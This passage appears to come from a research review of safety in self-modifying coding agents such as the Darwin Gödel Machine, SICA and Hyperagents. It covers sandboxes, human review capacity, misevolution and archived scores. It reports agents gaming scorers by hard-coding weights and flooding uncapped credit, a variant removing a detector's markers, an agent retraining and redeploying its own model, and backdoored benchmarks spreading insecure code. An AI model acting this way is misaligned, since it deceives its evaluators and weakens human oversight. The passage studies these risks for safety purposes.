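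The review threshold would miss a gradual problem. The DGM's total gain on SWE-bench was 0.30 on the same scale of 0 to 1, spread over 80 iterations. A harmful trait that did not affect the scores could also pass every check. No one knows how well the checks would work over many generations, because the kernel has never accepted a change that the system wrote for itself.

Ganesan reports that agents exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within one iteration. Two of the operator-written scoring programs remained exploitable for a full iteration before Ganesan fixed them. On a task to build the smallest possible neural network that adds ten-digit numbers, an agent got its parameter count down to one in two and a half minutes by rewriting the network's weights as constants in the program, which the scoring code didn't count. On another task, an agent searching telescope data for planets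 noticed that some kinds of findings earned uncapped extra credit, and it submitted 240 single dips in starlight and 39 pairs of dips as signs of planets. Neither agent needed access to anything outside its sandbox.

Ganesan also tried letting agents write the scoring programs. In three runs without human involvement, one agent chose a problem and wrote the scorer, another tried to fool the scorer, and a third checked the final result without seeing it. One of these scorers had its scale backwards, so a solution that beat the record would have scored worse than the one it replaced. None of the checks caught the error, which did no harm only because the agents didn't find a solution that beat the record.

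Ganesan saw no attempts to read hidden data or escape a sandbox, but didn't search the logs for them systematically, unlike Zelikman and colleagues, who did so with STOP's programs. Ganesan therefore calls this an absence of observed incidents, "not a measured rate". The same caution applies to the DGM, whose researchers report no evidence of harmful behaviour but don't give a rate of attempted escapes. A sandbox can contain an agent that tries to get out, so a run without damage is weak evidence of how often the agent tried.

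### Inherited traits

A harmful trait can spread even when the sandbox works perfectly and no agent does anything it forbids. For example, a variant that writes programs with a security flaw can score well and become a parent if the tests miss the flaw.

The experiments in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* show that this can happen in practice. The agents ran in containers, but later variants of all three systems tested wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks after evolving on a deliberately manipulated benchmark. The attack worked on the DGM only after the researchers altered one of its own prompts, so the result is weaker evidence about the DGM as published than about SICA and Hyperagents.

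Shah and Kathrotia make a similar distinction between safeguards. Read-only storage prevents direct tampering with a scorer, but they call the tools for stored memories and learned rules, such as tracking where each one came from, "primarily detective". The DGM's archive belongs in this category because it helps only after somebody has noticed the harmful trait.

### Use outside the experiment

A sandbox does not restrict a variant that someone has copied out of it. A DGM run mainly produces a folder of Python code, which people can run on another machine with a different model. Keeping the agents out of real development environments protected users during the study but did not make the agents themselves safer.

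The DGM's best SWE-bench scaffold also worked well with a newer model, and a flaw in a scaffold could presumably carry over too. Someone who uses such a scaffold will probably want to give it access to real files and services. Safe behaviour in a sandbox doesn't show what the agent would do with that access.

Zhang and colleagues also cite as a reason for confidence that the DGM's self-improvement was confined to its own Python code. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment that bears directly on the separate question of whether a narrow task can confine an agent by itself.

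Irregular, an AI security research company, used one copy of an open model to power a coding agent and another to power an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated ordinary English into an invented query language, and at first it got none of the held-out test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect output and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They did not mention training or replacing a model. The agent had access to the application's code and testing tools, as well as the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model.

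The agent concluded that the shared model was the source of the problem. It trained the model further and deployed the new version, which changed both the application and the model that would power future copies of the agent. In other experiments with this setup, Irregular found that such an update could have side effects, including the loss of a refusal the model had learned. Every service that used the model would then inherit the change.

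The agent used only tools the researchers had given it, and retraining a model is a legitimate way to repair an application, so this was not an escape. Agents were less likely to choose retraining when the application had a clear fix of its own, and capable models proposed retraining more reliably than they completed it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents will generally replace their own models, but it does show that giving an agent a routine task doesn't reliably limit what it changes, because it may find a solution that the person who wrote the instructions never considered.

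The DGM's agents could not have retrained their models, because they reached them through outside providers and had no access to the weights. The claim that their scope was confined holds up in this respect, mainly because of what the agents could access rather than because their task was narrow. A team that runs an open model on its own machines has to stop agents from retraining it. The Mendel Gödel Machine used such a model, and its containers let agents read the host's files but not write to them, which should have prevented an agent from overwriting the model.

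## Whether people can review what the agents change

A sandbox does little about a harmful trait that doesn't lower a variant's score and passes to its descendants. Somebody has to notice the trait. The builders of these agents often point out that people oversaw the experiments, but how much this helps depends on what those people did and when.

### Three things called human oversight

Researchers use the term "human oversight" for at least three activities. In prior approval, a person reads a change and decides whether the edited agent may run. In live monitoring, people watch a run and can stop it, but the program doesn't wait for their approval. In later review, people read the record after the changes have taken effect, perhaps after the experiment is over.

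Prior approval, live monitoring and later review differ in how much a harmful change can do before anyone acts. Prior approval stops the change from running, provided the reviewer recognises it as harmful. Live monitoring may let it run for minutes or days. By the time of a later review, many descendant agents may have inherited it, and until then only the sandbox limits the damage.

None of the self-modifying agents from 2025 and 2026 routinely required people to approve changes in advance. The Infinity Machine comes closest, because it holds unusually large gains for a person to check. People can monitor SICA live by following its events in a web interface. The DGM combined live monitoring with an archive for later review. In Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues report human oversight throughout, which suggests live monitoring. They document later review much better, having released their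 prompts, code changes and evaluation results for others to audit. The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps a tree of its variants, which people can review later.

Even prior approval guarantees little if the reviewer doesn't understand the change. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) say that approving AI-written work without understanding it is "meaningless". They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

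### The statements about the DGM

Zhang and colleagues describe the human role in the DGM in three places. In the abstract, they list "human oversight" among their safety precautions. In the safety discussion, they say they "actively monitor agent performance and code changes". In an appendix, they remark that the system evaluates modifications "without any human intervention".

All three statements are true if people watched the run but didn't make its decisions. The sentence in the appendix is only about how changes were evaluated, so it doesn't rule out that someone could have stopped the experiment. The ethics statement also fits this reading, because it describes the archive as useful for "rollback and post-hoc analysis", which both happen after a change has taken effect.

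On this reading, the researchers could still end the run, delete a variant and its descendants, or decline to publish the final agent, but they had no regular chance to act before an edited agent ran. The loop produced 80 agents in about 14 days, or one every 4.2 hours. If someone had read the new changes every morning, a harmful variant could have gone unread for up to a day while the loop made about six more agents. Over an unmonitored weekend, it would have made about 15. Only some of these would have descended from the harmful variant, since the program picks parents from the whole archive.

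Neither the safety discussion nor the ethics statement gives how often anyone looked at the changes or states whether they read every one. "Human oversight" describes the experiment accurately, but readers who take it to mean that people approved the changes will overestimate the protection.

### What a lineage can and cannot do

Besides tracing a problem to its source and undoing it, people can use the DGM's archive to compare changes. In the SWE-bench run, the DGM tried several ways to give its agents a more precise editing tool. One attempt added edits by line and by token (a small piece of text) and made the tool's file 162 lines longer. Another, node 24, let the agent replace a unique passage of text. It added only 30 lines to the tool, plus a 65-line test file, and many later improvements built on it. The archive keeps both changes and their scores, so people can study why one approach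 worked better.

But a lineage doesn't alert reviewers to problems or show how an agent will behave. A reviewer can see which lines changed and the request that led to the changes, but still has to work out their effects and judge whether those effects are acceptable.

Node 114, the variant that removed the markers its detector relied on, added or deleted only 23 lines in that change. A reviewer who knew what the markers were for could have found the problem in minutes. The researchers also had a reason to look because the variant's score was perfect. They would not have that reason with a harmful variant whose score was ordinary.

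Rollback is also less complete when agents learn from variants outside their own line of descent, because deleting a bad variant and its descendants may not remove what other agents learned from it. Each new SICA agent can draw on the whole archive, and Robeyns and colleagues found that early ideas for features, including poor ones, heavily influenced later ideas. In Hyperagents, the agents built their own memory of which generations had done well and why, and later generations consulted it.

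### How long it would take to read the changes

A rough calculation helps show when people could realistically read everything. If a run makes *N* changes of *L* lines each, and a reviewer reads *v* lines an hour, the work takes

hours = N × L / v.

For the DGM, *N* is 80. Suppose that an average change has 200 lines, including tests and deleted lines. This is a guess, but the two attempts at an editing tool made the code about 95 and 162 lines longer, and a reviewer must also read any code they replaced. Suppose too that a careful reviewer works 40 hours a week and reads 200 lines an hour, so each change takes an hour.

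| | One DGM run | A hundred times as many variants |
|---|---|---|
| Variants in two weeks | 80 | 8,000 |
| Variants per day | about 6 | about 570 |
| Hours to read every change | 80 | 8,000 |
| Full-time reviewers needed | 1 | 100 |
| Hours to read only variants that can still edit code | about 41 | about 4,100 |

One person could have read every change in the DGM run, but a run a hundred times larger would need a large department, even if reviewers read twice as fast.

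Prior approval was therefore practical at the DGM's scale. At $100 an hour, reading every change would have cost about $8,000, compared with around $22,000 for the run itself. Delay might have been a bigger problem than the expense, because agents finished at night would have had to wait until morning for review.

Reading the code is probably the smaller part of a review, since many faults show up only in what an agent does. If about 41 working variants each attempted 60 tasks and the other 39 attempted 10, the run produced about 2,850 task logs. At five minutes each, the logs would take nearly 240 hours to read, three times as long as reading the code.

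A hundredfold increase could come soon. In Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times, usually for between 50 and 200 iterations. At one new agent per iteration, the experiments in the main text produced roughly 6,400 variants, counting the comparison methods. Reading all their changes at the same rate would take one person more than three years, so the human oversight in those experiments probably did not include a close reading of every change.

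Zhang and colleagues warn that much more capable systems of this kind could outpace human auditing, but the estimate suggests that volume alone can cause the problem earlier. Bodkin and colleagues make this argument about AI research in general. They expect the amount of AI-written work to overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too advanced for experts to understand.

### A second model that watches

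SICA's overseer can do some of the monitoring that people don't have time for. A round of self-modification can take about an hour, which allows around 120 checks at the default interval of 30 seconds. The overseer can leave notes at each check for the next one.

Robeyns and colleagues give an example in which an agent is stuck in a loop while trying to install a program and has ignored an earlier message. The overseer cancels it and advises the agent that called it to try again with clearer instructions.

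The overseer's prompt requires it to warn an agent at least once before cancelling it, and tells it to cancel sparingly because starting again is expensive. These rules are sensible for an agent caught in a loop, but a warning may come too late for one that is deleting data. One instruction specifically about self-modification tells the overseer to step in immediately if an agent tests new tools on its own running code instead of on a separate copy.

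The overseer's view is also limited. To save space, SICA shortens long content before passing it on. The sample records that Robeyns and colleagues publish show only the opening words of each message. When the agent overwrites a file, they list the tool's name, the time taken and whether the overwrite succeeded. If the overseer usually sees something similar, it could notice an agent repeating itself but would probably miss a security flaw in the new code. Most commands in these records also finish within a second, so a harmful one could finish before the next check.

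SICA can also edit its overseer. Its utility function rewards low cost and speed, so if the overseer's checks raise the cost or slow the agent down, a version that checks less often could score higher. This is only a possibility, and none of the changes that Robeyns and colleagues list for the first 14 iterations of their main run concerns the overseer.

A better automated reviewer would read each code change in full before the new agent ran, and would stay outside the agent's control. It would still make mistakes. In Wang, Zhang and Shao's audit of harness tampering, a model that searched whole changes found about three quarters of the planted tampering. People could use such a model to decide which changes to read first, but they would still need to read the rest.

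### What happens when code outpaces reviewers

Most evidence on how people respond to large amounts of AI-written code comes from ordinary software development. The most detailed is in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it.

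The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review on average. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

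| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and to have approved much of the extra work without comment. They may still have read some of those changes carefully, so the number of comments is only a rough measure of attention.

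Reviewers don't seem to have scrutinized AI-written code less than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests from the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those written by AI were about as likely to get a human review as the others. The AI-written ones received slightly more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Human review declined across the company as volume grew, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically.

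The share of pull requests that got merged stayed nearly flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The result is consistent with automated reviewers doing a good job, but also with faults that nobody had yet found.

The study has further limits as evidence about self-modifying agents. It covers one company with generous AI budgets and a public productivity target. Its figures on review describe a trend, and the researchers cannot separate the effect of volume from the effect of the company's decisions about how to review code. The developers were also using AI to change a product, not running agents that rewrote themselves. The study still shows that an organisation that already had reviewers and an established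 review process let human review decline as output tripled. A research team with neither would presumably find close review harder to keep up.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, for pull requests with and without detectable AI use. The group most relevant to self-modifying agents is 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of pull requests. The share of their pull requests that received a human review fell from about 50% to below 30%, while the share for other contributions without detected AI use stayed near 80%. Some of the fall reflects a changing mix of projects, since the figure for the 42 accounts was about 40% in projects active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues defined this group by volume,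 so its work may not all come from AI.

Estimates of the level of review vary, perhaps because studies cover different projects and define review differently. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports that most pull requests from contributors working with AI were closed without explicit review. It also reports that developers who didn't own the code got AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

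### Reviewing a sample

If people can't read everything, they can examine a sample. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors choose a piece of AI research work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't explain it, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until they can. No AI company has yet tried this.

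Under the proposal's formula for random samples, if a fraction *f* of the work would fail an audit, *n* independent audits have a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of finding at least one failure. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if only 5% would.

Sampling therefore works well for detecting whether a team has generally lost track of its work, but poorly for finding a single harmful edit. If one of the DGM's 80 changes were harmful, a random check of 17 would include it about 21% of the time.

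Someone who wants to use a particular variant can check it more efficiently by reading its complete code, or every change in its line of descent, and ignoring the rest of the archive. Zhang and colleagues publish all the modifications that led to their best agents, so outsiders can check those agents too. This review protects people who use the final agent, but it happens after every variant in the archive has already run.

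## Whether safe behaviour survives repeated self-modification

Reviewers often can't read every change to a variant's code, and even a careful reading may not show how the variant will behave. Researchers can learn more by giving an agent the same safety test before and after it modifies itself. Several groups have done this since 2025, and their results are relevant to Zhang and colleagues' worry that the DGM's loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

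For repeated self-modification to erode safe behaviour, agents would have to lose some of that behaviour as they improve, and the loss would have to grow as later agents inherit it. There is now fairly good evidence that agents can lose safe behaviour. Evidence that the loss keeps growing is weaker, and most of it comes from agents built differently from the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM).

### Misevolution

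Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave the problem its name. In misevolution, an agent's own improvement process has harmful results that nobody intended, typically a loss of safe behaviour as a side effect. It can happen without an attacker. The researchers tested four routes by which an agent can change:

- **Model:** the agent trains its own language model, which changes the weights.
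- **Memory:** the agent stores records or lessons from past tasks and consults them later.
- **Tools:** the agent writes tools and reuses them, or adopts tools that it finds online.
- **Workflow:** the agent rearranges the steps by which it solves a task.

The DGM's agents mainly change their tools and workflow. Their models are frozen, so the first route is closed to them.

The table gives the main results for memory and workflow. The harmful requests come from RedCode-Gen, a benchmark in which agents are asked to write malicious code.

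| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent's memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| AFlow's workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% |
| AgentNet's memory (average of several models) | Responses that harmed a user or business | 0% | 71.8% |

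The SE-Agent result is the most relevant to the DGM. SE-Agent is a coding agent that summarises what worked on earlier tasks and uses these lessons on new ones. It spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, which the DGM also used, and its model's weights never changed. With the lessons in its prompt, it refused barely half of the harmful requests, down from almost all of them. A model's refusals can therefore depend heavily on its prompt, even when its weights are frozen.

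AFlow, which searches for better workflows, started with a single step that wrote an answer. After 20 iterations on ordinary programming problems, its best workflow wrote three answers and chose one. The choosing step tended to pick the most complete answer, which can be a harmful one. In one case, it rejected a program that only printed a message and chose one that actually communicated with an attacker's server. The DGM variants that pick the best of several attempts may have the same weakness, but the DGM's published results don't include a test of whether its evolved agents refuse harmful requests less often.

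In the AgentNet experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, linking certain responses to past success. In one case, a medical agent's memories linked reassurance to good feedback, and it told a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply. The models never made such mistakes without the memories. The experiment shows that misleading memories can do great harm, but it provides little evidence of how often agents would form such memories themselves.

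The tool experiments are harder to interpret as a loss of safety, because neither compared an agent with its earlier self, and an agent that had never improved itself might write equally insecure tools. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases when they wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a more sensitive one. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best of six models refused to turn the project into a tool only 7.28% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised this to 69.0%.

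Shao and colleagues also found that safety consistently declined in models that trained themselves on tasks they had generated. This finding has little bearing on the DGM as published, but it matters for any later version that trains its own model.

### Why agents might lose safe behaviour

Shao and colleagues offer three hypotheses about the causes. Developers add most safety training late, so it may be shallow and easily disturbed. Agents may trust their own records and outside material too much. A loop that keeps rewarding finished tasks and satisfied users may also strengthen a model's existing tendency to put task completion and user satisfaction ahead of caution.

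There is some evidence for the second explanation, excessive trust in past experience. The researchers told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and to decide for itself in each new situation. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the earlier drop. A similar instruction to AFlow's selection step raised refusals only from 5.6% to 13.1%. So if excessive trust is a cause, either it isn't the only one or a prompt instruction is too weak to correct it.

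*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that safety declined even when agents learned only from benign experience, and identifies records of carrying out tasks as a key driver. This is plausible, since an agent whose experience contains many completed requests and few refusals gets a skewed picture of its job. Because the decline occurred with benign experience alone, removing harmful examples would probably not solve the problem.

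### Whether self-modification is to blame

If an agent refuses less often after it has changed, that doesn't prove that a particular change was the cause. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, and a longer prompt might weaken refusals whatever it contained. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the misevolution study and proposes a stricter comparison.

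The researchers built 48 sequences of tasks for a personal assistant that handles a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In the first part of each sequence, one copy of the agent could revise its instructions, memory procedures or tools, while a paired copy could not. They then froze the first copy and gave both the same safety tests. For example, feedback on one task might lead the agent to write itself a rule about giving complete information, and the rule might later lead it to disclose access details that the recipient didn't need, while the unmodified agent kept them private. A separate model judged whether an earlier self-made change had caused each failure.

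The self-modifying agents completed more of the later tasks in all but one combination of model and type of change. In every combination, they also had safety failures that the judge attributed to changes they had made to themselves. The models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so the problem also occurs in newer models than those in the misevolution study.

Das and colleagues repeatedly revised the tasks to find cases where the modified agent failed and the unmodified one did not, so these failure rates don't show how often such agents fail in ordinary use. The search also partly explains the unmodified agents' good record. The study is convincing evidence that harmless-looking tasks can lead an agent to make changes that cause harm later, but measuring how often this happens would require a random sample of normal tasks.

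### Whether the loss grows over generations

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a simple argument that small losses could add up. If each generation complies with safety requirements 1% less often than its parent, then after *n* generations the remaining compliance is

0.99ⁿ of the original, or about 61% when *n* = 50.

If each generation lost 1% of its parent's safe behaviour, most tests would miss the change, but the loss would reach nearly 40% after about 50 generations. The 1% rate is assumed, and the calculation requires every generation to lose the same fraction. It also applies only to a single line of descent. The DGM's 80 iterations produced a branching tree, so its best agent probably had far fewer than 80 ancestors.

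The measured patterns differ from this curve and from one another. Shao and colleagues tracked two self-training models over 200 steps and saw a gradual decline. They also followed a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, then suddenly collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds please customers. That one conclusion seems to have caused most of the collapse, although the exact shape of the agent's curve is uncertain because the researchers used only ten test questions.

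*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) describes a third pattern, in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The models refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at first. Their refusal rate fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps of self-evolution and levelled off at around 70% to 75% by step 500. According to the paper, longer runs would probably bring a further collapse. The levelling off gives some reason to doubt this, although a lasting drop to 70% would still be serious.

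An archive like the DGM's can preserve both good and bad behaviour. Zhang and colleagues keep nearly every working agent eligible as a parent, so a variant that has lost a safe habit can keep producing descendants for the rest of the run, as can variants that kept the habit. If the habit doesn't affect the coding score, chance determines which of them has more descendants. If it lowers the score, selection favours the variants that lost it.

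*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* reports that harmful habits an agent learns from contaminated tasks often persist in its descendants, even after those descendants evolve on clean tasks.

### A permission that no longer holds

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* examines what happens to a failure after it enters a lineage of modified programs. Language models repeatedly edited small programs that had to check whether an action was allowed before performing it. The researchers could record every unauthorised action without using another model to judge it. They counted a program as fully correct only if it did all the permitted work, so it couldn't pass by refusing everything.

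The central example is a program that requests permission from a service before each action. A full check uses 12 units and the action uses 1, so every request uses 13. To reduce this, an editing model changes the program to store the answer. On later requests, the program checks only whether the permission's version number has changed, which uses 1 unit, so a repeated request uses 2. The new program passes all the tests because, in those tests, the version number changes whenever the permission does.

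The service then introduces delegated permission, so one user's access can depend on a grant to somebody else. When someone withdraws the original grant, the users who depended on it lose their access, but their version numbers stay the same. The program that relies on version numbers to detect changes finds none and keeps acting, while the first program stops because it still makes a full check every time.

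The researchers had told the editing models to preserve all the safety requirements, and the optimisation was correct when the model wrote it, but a new rule made it unsafe. In 72 histories (runs of repeated editing that each began with a correct program), the researchers introduced delegated permission or a similar rule after four generations. GPT-5.6 Sol had produced the current program in 24 of these histories, and 22 of those programs became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to fail by not doing work that was permitted, while Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. All 72 original programs stayed correct under the new rules.

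The strongest editor is not always the most dangerous. In another test, which used a real access-control library, Casbin, Sonnet produced the unsafe programs instead. Whether a shortcut becomes dangerous depends on the assumption behind it and on which rule changes next.

The pressure towards shortcuts is easier to establish. In the user-consent tasks, a program had to ask a simulated user before acting. In 60 of the 61 examined cases where a line of programs went from safe to unsafe, the new program was also cheaper. The same pressure could arise in SICA, whose score also rewards low cost and speed. It is weaker in the DGM, which scores only coding performance.

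### Old scores in an archive

After the rules changed, the researchers gave the editing models new tests that exposed the fault. The models quickly repaired the unsafe programs when each edit started from the current program. An archive could prevent this repair, because a program that had scored well under the old rules could still outrank a correctly repaired one.

To test this in existing systems, the researchers ran 48 histories with parts of OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolutionary search, and with the DGM's public functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and calculating scores. When the system chose programs by their old scores, 22 histories kept an unsafe program, even though each affected archive also contained a correct one. The unsafe programs were still in place after 100 edits.

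In one history that used the DGM's functions, the program from iteration 3 had a stored score of 0.108, but it would have scored zero under the new tests. The system kept selecting it even though correct programs from iterations 9 and 13 were already in the archive. When the researchers updated the scores, the system switched to the program from iteration 13 before any model had written new code.

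They compared the two approaches after 60 edits. The independent tests combined events in ways that the original tests did not.

| Scores used, 48 histories each | Unsafe on original tests | Fully correct on original tests | Unsafe on independent tests | Fully correct on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores kept | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Scores updated by re-testing | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

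Of the 48 histories, 24 used the DGM's functions. When the system kept the old scores, 13 of these 24 ended with a program that was unsafe on the independent tests, compared with only one when the system updated the scores.

The three remaining failures show the limit of re-testing. One program stored separate permission decisions for different requests but a single version number for all of them. Checking one request updated that number, which made an outdated decision about another request look current. The original tests never combined requests in that order. Even a recent pass therefore shows only that a stored variant is safe in the situations those tests covered.

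This also weakens the idea that an archive lets people return to a known safe version. For each of the 72 earlier histories, the researchers took the latest program that had passed all the old tests before the rules changed. Under the new rules, 20 of these programs were unsafe and another 15 failed in other ways. Shao and colleagues recommend marking safe checkpoints so that people can restore them, but the mark needs to include which tests the checkpoint passed, and someone has to repeat those tests if conditions have changed. Shah and Kathrotia now advise re-testing archived scaffolds whenever safety policies change.

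When the system re-tested only the parent programs, which the next edits start from, 22 of the 72 histories still ran an unsafe program. None did, as measured by the original tests, when the system re-tested the program about to run, even if it still chose parents by their old scores.

The DGM's published runs would not have had this exact problem, because the benchmark stayed the same throughout. The problem would arise if someone later returned to the archive with new safety requirements, and perhaps a new model, since each recorded score applies to a scaffold together with the model that ran it. The DGM's functions don't update old scores when the evaluation changes. According to the researchers' reading of the source code, neither does the part of SICA that selects its best agent.

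### When every candidate fails

A system can test its programs properly and still run an unsafe one. At each step in these experiments, the system chose between the current program and two proposed replacements. When all three failed the tests, a common rule was to keep the current program.

The researchers started from 42 programs that had already failed and gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 4.5 one attempt to repair each. Every candidate failed in six of GPT's cases and eight of Sonnet's. Keeping the current program was unsafe in all 14 cases. Restoring the first program, which was known to be correct under the rules then in force, was safe in all 14. Both comparisons used the same proposals and test results, so the difference came entirely from the rule for choosing which program to run.

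In a larger follow-up with 198 histories, the current program was unsafe at 346 points after full testing began. Each time, the system had rejected every candidate and kept its existing code. Qwen accounted for 345 of these cases, Sonnet for one and GPT for none. Better editors therefore make this situation rarer, but the system still needs a rule for handling it.

The choice of which program to edit also affected repairs. With the three weaker original editors, 14 of the 42 failed programs were still unsafe after six generations of editing the current code, compared with one when each edit started from the first program. An editor given a faulty program may preserve the faulty idea. Starting from the first program had almost no advantage with GPT and Sonnet. When they edited the current code, GPT left no unsafe programs and Sonnet left one.

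Restoring an old program works only if at least one stored program still passes. In 24 histories, another rule change made every stored program invalid, including the first. The only safe choice then was to pause until an editor produced a correct repair. The repair took one generation in 23 of these histories and two in the other.

### How far the permission experiments reach

The models that wrote the edits never changed during these experiments, and the programs they edited were small authorisation components. The study therefore doesn't test the self-reinforcing loop that Zhang and colleagues worry about, in which an agent with weakened judgment builds a successor with even weaker judgment. It used the DGM's selection code but none of its coding agents. The tests and safety rules were correct and came from outside the system, whereas in real use people may have to write both without knowing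 every danger.

A less artificial trial had a different result. The researchers let models improve how customer service agents for an airline and a shop used conversation history and notes, then tested what the agents would do after a customer withdrew consent. The agents proposed an unauthorised action in 63 of 672 test queries before any editing and in 57 after six generations, so repeated modification did not make this fault more frequent. The trial was short and covered only one kind of failure, but it suggests that not every self-modifying agent becomes less safe.

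### What the remedies cost

The researchers measured improvement as the reduction in cost from the first program's. The table shows the results after 12 generations in 288 histories across four kinds of authorisation task, using models instructed to reduce the programs' cost. Except where the table shows otherwise, the system used only some of its tests until generation 4, edited the current program, and kept that program if every candidate failed.

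| Rule | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Average cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further safeguard | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Start each edit from the first program | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorised actions as they occur | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Run all tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |
| Return to an earlier program that passes current tests | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |

Full testing and rollback each reduced savings by about 17 percentage points. The true loss is smaller, since some programs in the first row achieved their savings only by skipping checks or permitted work. The loss also depends on the editor. In a separate set of consent tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs saved 75.8% and stayed correct in every generation.

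Blocking unauthorised actions prevented harm but didn't repair the programs, and 35 of them still failed to do some of what they should. Pausing has the most obvious drawback, since a paused system does no work. In the trial where every stored program had become invalid, only one of the 24 histories had to pause for an extra generation, but the pause could be much longer with a weaker editor or a harder repair.

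The table leaves out the cost of testing. If each new program handled only one batch of routine work before the next edit, testing cost more than the improvements saved. With 100 batches per program, the total cost including tests was about 63% of the first program's cost under full testing and 65% under rollback. Re-testing is therefore worth its cost when people use each version heavily, but it is harder to justify on cost alone in a research run that replaces its agents every few hours.

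Running SWE-bench again on the DGM's whole archive could be expensive. A short safety test would probably cost far less, and the system could run it only on variants about to be used or modified, skipping the many that stay unused.

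## Whether the code should be released openly

Whoever runs a self-modifying agent decides whether to keep it in a sandbox, read its changes and re-test old variants. Publishing the code lets anyone make these decisions, not just the few people in the original laboratory who know the system well. Most research groups in this field have published their code.

### What the groups released

Zhang and colleagues put the DGM on GitHub, including the first agent, its tools, the prompts, the evaluation code and the loop that runs the search. They link to the model outputs from all the paper's experiments. The Hyperagents repository is similar, with the logs in a compressed archive. Liu and colleagues published the code of the Mendel Gödel Machine, and the AI Scientist's code is public.

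Licence terms vary between projects. SICA has an MIT licence, according to Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, a catalogue entry that reproduces the project's instructions. This licence lets people use, change and sell the code if they keep the copyright notice. Hyperagents has a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms. The AI Scientist's licence requires users to disclose the AI's role in any paper they produce with it.

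The DGM and Hyperagents repositories carry an identically worded warning that the software runs untrusted code written by a model. The researchers consider overtly malicious actions highly unlikely "under our current settings and with the models we use", but they add that the code may still behave destructively and that anyone who uses the repository accepts the risk. Their reassurance covers only their own settings and models, so it does not extend to a user who substitutes a newer model.

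Robeyns and colleagues are more direct in their instructions for SICA, which tell users always to run the agent in the supplied Docker container because it can execute shell commands and might accidentally damage files. They claim only that the container offers "some isolation". The container also receives the user's keys for paid model services, and the agent can visit web pages if given further credentials. The container therefore protects the user's files better than the user's accounts.

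Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve in May 2025 but kept its code private. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write and improve programs for problems whose solutions a computer can score, such as finding faster ways to multiply matrices. It isn't strictly a self-modifying agent, because it improves other programs rather than its own scaffold, though Google DeepMind reported using it to speed up part of Gemini's training. The company published a paper and results that others could check. Within weeks, an independent developer released an open reimplementation called OpenEvolve.

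### The DGM's release plan and its repository

In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues say what they plan to release and with which protections. The table compares this plan with the repository's README, the page of instructions a visitor sees first.

| Planned | In the README |
|---|---|
| Code and prompts | Both, including the full self-modification loop |
| Evaluation harness | Code for SWE-bench and Polyglot |
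| Full logs | A link to the model outputs from all the paper's experiments |
| Default sandboxing | Instructions to set up Docker before running the program |
| Guardrails | Nothing specific beyond Docker and the warning |
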